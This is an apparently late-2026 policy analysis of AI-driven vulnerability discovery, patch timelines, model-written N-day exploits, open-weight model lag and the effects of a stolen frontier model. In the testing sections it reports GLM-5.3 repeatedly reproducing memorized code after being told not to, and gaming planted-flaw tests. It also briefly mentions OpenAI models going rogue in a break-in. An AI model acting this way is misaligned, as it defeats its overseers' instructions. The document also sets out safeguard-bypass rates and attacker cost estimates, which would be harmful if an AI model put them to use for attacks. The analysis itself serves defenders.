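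The service launched that day, OSS Scanner, sends unreviewed findings to open-source projects that sign up for it, so maintainers do the checking instead of Anthropic's reviewers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the developers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Curl also receives reports from many other people. According to KIberblick, since 26 October it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so attackers can read about those flaws as soon as the developers do.

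VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes. According to KIberblick, that is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 also includes flaws that maintainers fixed without answering the report. The larger number better reflects how many flaws maintainers have fixed. VulnCheck is right about the trend, though. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings to its total, while the number marked "fixed" rose by 15.

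### Repairs by a software maker's own staff

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has done much better. Firefox 150 fixed all 271 flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

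Mozilla can assign its own staff to fix flaws and decides when to release the patches. During earlier work on Firefox 148, Anthropic also sent it short test cases, demonstrations of each flaw and proposed repairs. SC Media reports that these helped Mozilla's developers trust the findings and fix the problems.

Other companies have also been quick to repair their own code. Anthropic's business customers used its security tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its release. OpenAI reported in June that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from its tool as fixed since March, across more than 30,000 codebases. Some of those findings may be trivial. The work also still takes a lot of people. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a sprint in which more than 250 staff found and fixed flaws in the company's own systems.

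Volunteers who maintain open-source software have less time. In May, serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found took two weeks to fix on average. But that average presumably covers only the flaws that had been fixed by then, 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

### Thirty days instead of ninety

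People who report flaws usually give the software's maker 90 days before they publish the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, for reports Anthropic makes from 1 January 2027. Once a fix is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing the full technical details. It says it is seeing more cases of different people finding the same flaw, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for three months.

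Anthropic is keeping its seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. That limit matters most for leaked exploits, since they may go unnoticed until an attacker uses them.

A shorter deadline will probably make some maintainers work faster, but others will miss it. Anthropic would then publish a flaw that has no fix, and anyone with a capable model could start work on an exploit. The company has not applied the old deadline strictly. In November, some of its reports on serious flaws were still unpublished after more than 90 days, and it gave those projects another 30 days. It will also allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in a shared technical standard.

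Defenders can sometimes block an attack before the fix is in place. Over two months in the autumn, OpenAI coordinated the response to critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Calif had found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz had found the same flaws independently. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections to be ready before the flaws became public. A company that filters traffic to thousands of websites can protect them all at once, even if their owners are slow to update. Such coordination is hard to repeat for hundreds of flaws a month.

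### From a finished fix to a restarted machine

A fix protects users only once they are running it. Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly every week instead of about once a month, and Chrome also updates weekly. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), examined 18 Firefox security fixes from early 2026 and found a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and the release of a version containing it. Firefox then downloads the update automatically, and the user only has to restart the browser.

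Microsoft doesn't publish Windows source code, so outsiders first see a fix when the update comes out, normally on the second Tuesday of the month. Xiao and colleagues used Windows Autopatch, a service that manages updates for organisations, as an example of fairly fast patching. The service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart on day 11, but many companies are far slower.

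Attackers used to be slow too. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw that affected many companies in 2023, took about two weeks to appear. In the security company Mandiant's 2020 analysis of 25 N-days, which Xiao and colleagues cite, 16 took a month or more to exploit. An organisation on the Autopatch schedule would usually have patched in time to stop such attackers. Those figures predate models that can write exploits, so they probably greatly overstate how long attackers take now.

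### Fixes as raw material

Xiao and colleagues tested how long the work takes a model. They gave six Claude models the 18 Firefox fixes, without internet access or the private reports behind the fixes, and ran each model three times on each fix. The models attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, which is easier than attacking the full browser.

Mythos Preview demonstrated 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It then built working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Users would have waited another 18 days for the release that fixed the flaw behind that first exploit. Claude Opus 4.8, a public model, built two exploits with its safeguards off.

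The researchers repeated the test with 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, for which the models had only compiled programs to work from. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for about $2,000 each. An attacker would already need access to the machine to use them. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model could crash the system with 13 of those. If updates went out at Autopatch's pace, the model would have finished all eight exploits before any device received the update. Even when a model writes an exploit in hours, an attack takes longer because the rest of the operation still takes time.

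In October the research group Epoch AI tried the same approach with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model attacked the complete Firefox browser using only information that was public when each version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had put in its code but not yet shipped. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, visiting a web page was enough for the attacker to receive a file from the visitor's computer.

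Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal would probably have to pay for some of that work too, but only once.

Weekly releases did not stop this attack. If a new version comes out every seven days and the model needs at most two days to break it, the attacker has a working exploit for at least five days out of seven. A year of this would cost about $52,000. That is well below the price of a zero-day browser exploit, though the model's exploits give less than the full control of the machine that zero-day buyers expect. If Mozilla shipped fixes to users within a day or two of publishing them, an attacker with the same model would have little or no time to use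 an exploit.

The most recent versions were harder to exploit. Besides a published fix, the model needed an undisclosed flaw to get past Firefox's protections. It found one, even though Mozilla had already used a stronger model to help fix hundreds of flaws. In April, Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer for Firefox, had said that defenders could "finally find them all". The researchers reported the new flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

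That undisclosed flaw also matters for leaked exploits. The entry point in these attacks changed with each release, but an attacker could keep using the same bypass of the protections until Mozilla learned of it. Someone who had stolen such a bypass from an agency could combine it with a free model, which would supply a new entry point every week. On its own, the stolen bypass would be useless as soon as Mozilla fixed the matching entry point.

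The researchers also spent about $100,000 on attacking Chrome with GLM-5.3, which failed. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open models, since an attack might succeed with better instructions or a stronger model. They mention that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, may be better at this kind of work. None of the companies that ran GLM-5.3 for them, including Z.ai, blocked the attacks.

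Ament and colleagues want software makers to keep fixes private until the fixes are ready to release, and to move them from test versions to users faster. They also advise against simultaneously publishing fixes for flaws that an attacker could combine. Open-source projects would have to give up some openness to follow this advice, and fewer outsiders could check a fix before its release.

Attackers have many more disclosed vulnerabilities to work with than they did a year ago. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws.

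So far attackers have used few of the flaws found with AI. VulnCheck has tracked 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic and knows of attacks on two of them. That is about 0.5%, close to the rate for disclosed flaws in general, though many of the 442 are recent. Still, a criminal with a model would presumably ignore most fixes and work on the few in software worth attacking.

### What faster patching does to a stolen set of exploits

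Most of the delays above do not apply when an owner knows which exploits it has lost. A working exploit proves that its flaw is real, so nobody has to spend weeks confirming it. The list is also short, and a vendor with 30 urgent reports has an easier job than a volunteer with a queue of unverified ones. AI can help write and test the repairs, including versions for older releases.

Suppose the owner warns vendors on the day of the theft, each repair takes two weeks, as in Glasswing's early average, and machines receive the repairs on the Autopatch schedule. The exploits would stop working on well-managed machines after about 25 days. If the theft went unreported, about 27 of the 30 would still work after 25 days, given the six-month half-life used earlier. Faster patching therefore helps a great deal against a fixed arsenal, if the owner knows about the theft and warns vendors.

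Faster patching may lead thieves to use stolen exploits at once, because they have little reason to save an exploit for careful spying if they expect it to last a month. This could bring more attacks in the first days after a leak, even if it reduces the total.

If nobody notices that exploits have been stolen, faster patching can't help until somebody else finds the flaws they use. Large AI searches make that discovery more likely. A spy agency or broker that had kept a few Firefox exploits since 2025 may well have lost the use of some in April, when Mozilla fixed 14 months' worth of bugs in 30 days, though nobody outside such organisations can check.

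### What it does to a stolen model

Faster patching affects a model's zero-day exploits only after somebody has found the flaws. Even then, the effect is only proportional, so halving the exploits' life halves the size of the collection in the long run, as in the earlier illustration.

N-day exploits need a different calculation, because the fix itself starts the clock. The thief can use each exploit from the time the model finishes it until the fix reaches users. The average number that work at any moment is:

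working N-day exploits = exploitable fixes per day × (patch gap − time to write an exploit)

Both times are in days. If the patch gap is shorter than the writing time, the result is zero. The next table uses invented numbers. It assumes that the model needs two days to write each exploit and can exploit four of the fixes that a browser maker publishes in a 30-day month. The last column raises the number of exploitable fixes to 14, the same 3.5-fold increase that Emberson found in serious disclosures.

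| Patch gap | Working exploits, 4 exploitable fixes a month | Working exploits, 14 exploitable fixes a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| 14 days | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 7 days | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 days | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 days | 0 | 0 |

If a browser maker cuts its patch gap from about a month to two weeks but publishes 3.5 times as many fixes, the thief has 5.6 working exploits instead of 3.7. The browser maker would have to cut the gap to ten days to bring that number back down to 3.7.

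The thief needs only one working exploit to attack a browser. If fixes appear at random times, the chance of having at least one at a given moment is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the average in the table. With a seven-day gap, the chance is about 49% for four exploitable fixes a month and 90% for 14. With a three-day gap and 14 fixes, it is 37%.

The last row is the best news for defenders. Shortening the patch gap reduces a model's N-day exploits slightly more than proportionally, and a gap shorter than the time needed to write an exploit stops them entirely. But that writing time is falling. GLM-5.3 needed 12 hours in its fastest Firefox attack, while Mythos Preview needed less than one hour for its easiest fix, though against a simpler target. A one-day patch gap might therefore stop one model's exploits but not the next model's.

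The table also counts only the harm from publishing fixes. Each fix removes a flaw that a thief's model might otherwise have found and kept as a zero-day, which would have stayed usable for much longer. For browsers, which update themselves within days, publishing more fixes probably still does more good than harm.

Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of flaws than race to patch them. They suggest rewriting critical parts of programs in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, and adding protections that make whole types of exploit fail. These measures reduce both how many exploits a model can make and how long each one lasts. But they take years, and a thief with a stolen model has an advantage in the meantime.

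### Machines that rarely or never get the fix

Industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household devices often don't benefit from faster patching. Xiao and colleagues list the usual reasons: owners can update only in fixed maintenance periods, the manufacturer controls the software, or a contract requires the machine to stay on. Some manufacturers have also stopped making updates, as Microsoft did for Windows XP.

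A fix can take several steps to reach such a device. Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and wrote an exploit that could have let an attacker make a fake bank website look genuine. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, but every manufacturer that built the old version into a product still has to add the new one to its own software and get customers to install it. Meanwhile, anyone with a model can use it to study the public fix for clues to the flaw.

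On a device that nobody updates, an exploit lasts as long as the device does, however quickly vendors write fixes and whether the exploit was stolen or written by a stolen model. The number of exploits then matters less, because an attacker needs only one that works. The model's main advantage is that it can write exploits for unusual equipment that nobody thought worth the effort before. An agency's collection may contain nothing for a particular make of hospital pump or factory controller. To write an exploit for one with the model, the thief still needs a copy of the device's software, and perhaps the device itself for testing.

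AI companies have begun to help the operators of these systems. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an October programme in which Anthropic is working with 11 companies to bring Claude to defenders of industrial systems. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reports that Anthropic merged Glasswing and its programme for verified security professionals into three levels of access in the same month. OpenAI is offering $1 billion of subsidised access to Daybreak over six months to groups that include infrastructure operators, local governments and community banks.

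An operator can use a model to find exposed machines and help test an update before a maintenance period. The model can't supply a fix that the manufacturer has not made, or shut down a power station to install one. Until the operator replaces the old equipment, the practical protection is to keep it off the internet, separate it from office computers and monitor the few connections it needs.

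## What happened when a model of this kind became free to download?

Criminals and spies don't have to steal a capable model if they are willing to wait for a free one. The wait depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and that lag also limits how long a stolen model gives its thief something nobody else can get.

### How far behind the free models are

AISI measured the lag in July 2026 by giving open and closed models the same tests. It matched each open model with a closed one that did about as well, then counted the months between their release dates. The first set of tests had 70 short tasks in skills such as exploiting flaws, taking apart compiled programs and breaking encryption. The easiest suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest eight needed someone with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each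 task. The second set was AISI's cyber ranges, including a simulated company network called The Last Ones.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. On the range, The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from these two comparisons. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2 separately and also judged its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, was five months behind on the short tasks and did considerably worse on the range.

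AISI trusts the ranges less because it has only a few of them, and because a model may stall either when it can't do the next step or when it loses track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at the developers' advertised prices.

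Epoch AI found a longer lag for the newer GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that combines results from several hacking tests. GLM-5.3 scored highest of the open-weight models, matching the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this finding to 16 October and also lists a May estimate of a four-month lag for AI capabilities in general.

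A lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3, announced in August, level with the leading models of January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. In Anthropic's test, however, GLM-5.3 was almost level with Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws in a browser engine. Both results can be right, because a model can be four months behind at one kind of hacking and seven months behind on the average of several.

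*How far behind are open models?* describes two problems with all estimates of this lag. The first model to pass a given score has often had some luck, so if testers run more closed models than open ones, open models would look further behind than they are. It is also unclear which date a gap belongs to. OpenAI's o1-preview passed one threshold in September 2024 and the open model DeepSeek R1 passed it 4.3 months later, so 4.3 months could be the gap as of either release.

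When someone steals a model in April, nobody can measure how long free models will take to catch up with it until they do. The estimates available in April are based on past gaps, so they are too long if open developers are speeding up, and too short if closed models have just made a jump that others will struggle to copy.

The lag in the table also starts at the closed model's release, which may not be the day of the theft.

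| When the theft happens | Thief's lead if the lag is four months | Thief's lead if the lag is seven months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months before the model's release | 7 months | 10 months |
| On the day of release | 4 months | 7 months |
| Three months after release | 1 month | 4 months |

A thief therefore gains most from a model that the laboratory has not yet released. AISI calls the lag "preparation time", because defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to fix their systems. Someone who steals the model at the start can attack during the same months.

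### Two weeks of safety work

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after security assessments and work on its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety reasons in public for delaying a release of weights (Baptista and Chen, Reuters).

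According to the same report, Z.ai had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, a downloaded copy would include only the trained refusals. The two weeks were more useful for finding flaws. Axios reported that Z.ai credited its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical, including some in the Linux kernel. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for free.

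Maintainers who fixed the serious flaws Mythos Preview found in the spring took about two weeks on average. A maintainer who heard from Z.ai on the day of the announcement might therefore have barely finished before the weights came out. Most flaws take longer, and nobody could have confirmed and repaired 2,400 in that time. Z.ai's delay was a real but small precaution, and Project Glasswing had given defenders a far longer head start.

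The weights came out in late August under the MIT licence, which lets anybody use, change and resell them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned on 17 August about open-weight models with cyber skills near the best available. Like Anthropic, OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it had a commercial reason to object.

GLM-5.3 is free to download but costs money to run. Its roughly 753 billion parameters take up about 377 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which fits on one server with eight H100 chips. At the rental price of $3 per chip per hour used earlier, that server costs about $17,500 a month, a third of the cost of running the stolen 1.4-terabyte model. Many criminal groups could pay that, and the others could rent time from somebody already running the model.

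### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and, according to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own tests. In the ExploitBench run, GLM-5.3 wrote 50 complete exploits and Mythos Preview wrote 56. If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be due to chance.

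The same comparison shows how fast an ability can spread. In April, Mythos Preview was the only model known to write such exploits with any regularity, and a few dozen organisations had access to it. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model that wrote them about as often. As recently as July, the strongest open model, Kimi K3, had written none.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated attacks. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, and failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when customers think open models are dangerous, so its choice of comparison deserves some suspicion. But CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with exploit development.

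*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The test had 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, and each required the model to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to show similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

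Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 benefited from code it had memorized in training. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them, and memorized code helped in roughly 80% of the successful runs they reviewed. A model that has memorized the original version of a program can spot a planted flaw by comparing the two. This would not have worked on the FreeBSD flaw, which had been in the code for 17 years, because the memorized version would have contained it too. It would not work on private software either. Scores from planted flaws therefore probably exaggerate how well GLM-5.3 finds real zero-days. Irregular has seen closed models do the same thing, so this doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 is further behind them than it looks.

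GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the researchers explicitly told it not to. Criminals may not mind an AI agent that breaks rules in a test, but a spy agency would, because an agent that accessed even one machine it was told to avoid could reveal the operation.

Japan's AI Safety Institute followed with a fourth assessment on 30 October, 日本時事新聞 reported. Across the tests, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at turning known flaws into exploits, but was clearly behind the best closed models at running a whole attack. There is much less evidence about how well it finds flaws that nobody has pointed out.

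### The autumn of 2026

For about a month after the release, not much seemed to happen. Then a series of critical flaws in widely used software came to light, which some people called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) names two of them: PHP2Shell, in the PHP programming language, and a flaw in GitLab, a service where companies store and build their code. Reported hacks also rose, and the Wall Street Journal described security emergency responders as strained. Lambert works on open language models and writes a newsletter about them.

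A wave of disclosed flaws is different from a wave of attacks, and a free model may not have caused either. The PHP flaws seem to be the ones whose repair OpenAI coordinated, and Calif had found one of those with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. PHP would therefore still have had an emergency in October if GLM-5.3 had never been released.

At the end of the month, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert mentions the theft but thinks the industry's long history of hacks makes it a poor sign of new danger. Reports from November support his caution, since nothing they describe required a model that writes exploits. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record, and Futurism's account of the exchange's investigation describes months of preparation, including fake job interviews. The thieves also hijacked one of Binance's AI tools.

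The best evidence that free models have helped attackers is the rise in AI-driven attacks since September, which Britain's NCSC attributed largely to free hacking frameworks running on cheap open models or on resold access to closed ones. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights just before September, but GLM-5.2 had been free since June, and a less capable model would probably have been enough to exploit the known weaknesses that the attackers used. The NCSC's attribution also doesn't separate the effect of open models from that of resold access.

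In August, just before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. The attackers could not have downloaded GLM-5.3, because its weights had not been released. They may not have used a downloadable model at all, since an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

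When attackers run a model themselves, investigators have little evidence that it was used. The developer has no record of their requests, and an exploit does not usually show which model wrote it. Unless the police seize a server or the attackers leave their tools exposed, the only evidence is the attack itself. As of December 2026, there seems to be no public case in which investigators traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Criminals may have used it very little, or they may have used it often without anyone being able to identify it.

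### A model with its hacking skills reduced

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, took a different approach with the next strong open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it introduced the model on 24 October, it announced that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) found it unusual that a launch post described frankly how the company had measured the model's exploit writing and then reduced it.

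In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI described the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights by 4 November. The company reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming tasks, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. If the company's figures are accurate, a developer can keep a model near the top in programming while making it worse at writing exploits.

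It is unclear how long the reduction will last. Further training made GLM-5.2 much better at writing exploits, and a group with enough chips and expertise could try the same on Kimi K3.1 Pro, though that model is much larger. Most criminals would just use GLM-5.3. Reducing a model's hacking ability helps only if the other open models of its time are no better at hacking. The benefit might last longer if other developers did the same, because the best free model for hacking would then stay about as capable as GLM-5.3 while software makers kept fixing flaws.

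Ament and colleagues suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro may be better than GLM-5.3 at attacking browsers. This seems to conflict with Moonshot's account, and only tests on the published weights could settle the question.

### Would a leaked Mythos have been a disaster?

A few weeks before the October wave, Lambert had argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected a leak to cause more security incidents and be bad for society, but saw this as "an acceleration" of what was already happening. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which had reached Mythos's level. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public sign that much had changed. He also thought that warnings about open models amounted to a prediction, which events were about to prove wrong.

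On 30 October he looked for the statements he had been arguing against. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile state hackers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had written that attackers would get a "cornucopia" of zero-day exploits for nearly all software, causing chaos. Anthropic had warned in its Glasswing announcement that such capabilities would soon spread and that the consequences "could be severe".

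Lambert largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software, and he gave more credit to people who had soberly described this as a period of instability. He still thought people would muddle through.

His description of an acceleration has held up fairly well. British officials saw AI-assisted attacks rise in the autumn, and these were faster, cheaper versions of familiar attacks. By early December, nobody had reported an attack like WannaCry or NotPetya that came from a free model.

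The argument from GLM-5.3 to Mythos is weaker. Lambert assumed that the two were equally capable, which Anthropic's browser-engine test supports but Epoch AI's index does not. If GLM-5.3 is worse than Mythos Preview at finding new flaws or running long attacks, its quiet first month is less useful for judging what Mythos would have done.

He also compared April with late August, by which time Mozilla had fixed the hundreds of flaws that Mythos had found in Firefox. In April, a criminal with the same model could have searched for those flaws in the browser of anyone who had not yet received the fixes, but by late August this was no longer possible. So for software like Firefox, we can learn little from the GLM-5.3 case about the effects of a leak in April.

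The head start helped open-source projects much less. By November, their maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. Attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August found that software in nearly the same condition as in April. No publicly known disaster followed there either, which is the strongest evidence in the record for Lambert's view.

In his October post he used the Firefox experiment to make a different point, that a browser exploit is only one step because the attacker still needs a website and people to visit it. But some criminals already have both, as the MoldyRoost and DeadTag operations against iPhones show. For groups like these, finding a working exploit is probably harder than finding victims, and a free model helps them find one.

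Mowshowitz predicted chaos and a great supply of flaws. The prediction about flaws has largely come true, since disclosures of serious vulnerabilities have risen far above their earlier peak, but the chaos has not occurred. Lambert calls Mowshowitz's prediction the more reasonable of his examples and thinks the trouble has so far stayed with the companies that run large digital services.

Anthropic's warning is hard to fault because it was so vague. The company correctly forecast that the capability would spread quickly, which happened in under five months, but "could be severe" is compatible with almost any outcome. The warning also served Anthropic's interests, since the company was announcing a programme that restricted access to its own product, although that doesn't make the warning false.

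Saxe's predictions have perhaps held up best. In June he argued that GLM-5.2 mattered more than Mythos, because attackers could now run long hacking tasks in private on a model nearly as good as the best. He also forecast a black market in hosting and harnesses, close to what the NCSC described in November. On that view, GLM-5.3 was not the turning point, since most attackers had what they needed two months earlier.

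An essay on Lawfare goes further and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and spend less effort on export bans and compulsory guardrails. That time has not arrived, since GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos 5 and still needs a server with hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory. If the essay is right about the trend, though, a leak brings forward something that would have happened anyway, and the harm it causes is the extra damage done during the months that defenders lose. Those months can still matter a great deal, as the eight months before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue did for Microsoft.

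### Public release and secret theft

Lambert imagined Mythos accidentally becoming an open-weight model that anybody could download, while Wiblin imagined criminals or a hostile state getting hold of it, and perhaps nobody else. What happened after August is relevant to Lambert's scenario but provides very little evidence about Wiblin's.

When weights are public, defenders get them too. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Software makers that lacked access to Mythos could test their own code with GLM-5.3 as soon as it came out. A stolen model helps only the thief, and the developer's partners if the developer uses its own copy to search for vulnerabilities.

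The formula from the discussion of abundant flaws shows how much this matters, again with invented numbers. Suppose a set of programs has 1,000 flaws, anyone who searches with the model finds 60% of them, and defenders without it have found 5%.

| Event | Share that defenders have found | Usable flaws for each attacker | Who has the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret theft, before defenders search | 5% | 570 | One thief |
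| Public release, before defenders search | 5% | 570 | Everybody |
| Secret theft, after defenders search | 60% | 240 | One thief and some defenders |
| Public release, after defenders search | 60% | 240 | Everybody |

A head start for defenders removes more than half of what each attacker can use, whichever kind of leak it is. GLM-5.3's release was between the second row and the fourth, because large companies with access to Mythos had already searched their own software but many small projects had not. A public leak of Mythos on the day it was announced would have been much closer to the second row.

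If defenders get no head start, a public release is worse than a secret theft by this simple count, because every attacker gets the 570 flaws at once. But defenders also know about the release, so those who can search will start immediately and the number of usable flaws will begin to fall. After a secret theft, defenders have no special reason to hurry, so the thief's 570 flaws could stay usable until defenders happened to search the same code. Few people would have equally good tools for that search until the first comparable free model came out.

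A public release is also easier to notice than a theft. CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Japan's institute all tested GLM-5.3 within about two months of its announcement, and hundreds of security teams knew what to prepare for. Nobody outside the thief's organisation would test a stolen model. An intelligence service would probably use it against a few chosen networks, where a break-in can go unnoticed for years. Such an operation would not show up in the NCSC's count of criminal attacks. So if somebody had stolen Mythos Preview in April and used it carefully, the public record for the autumn of 2026 could look just as it does.

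GLM-5.3 would have ended most of that thief's technical lead in late August. By then the thief would have had more than four months to break into networks and stockpile zero-day exploits. An equally capable free model lets defenders look for the same flaws, but it does not remove the thief from networks the thief has already entered.
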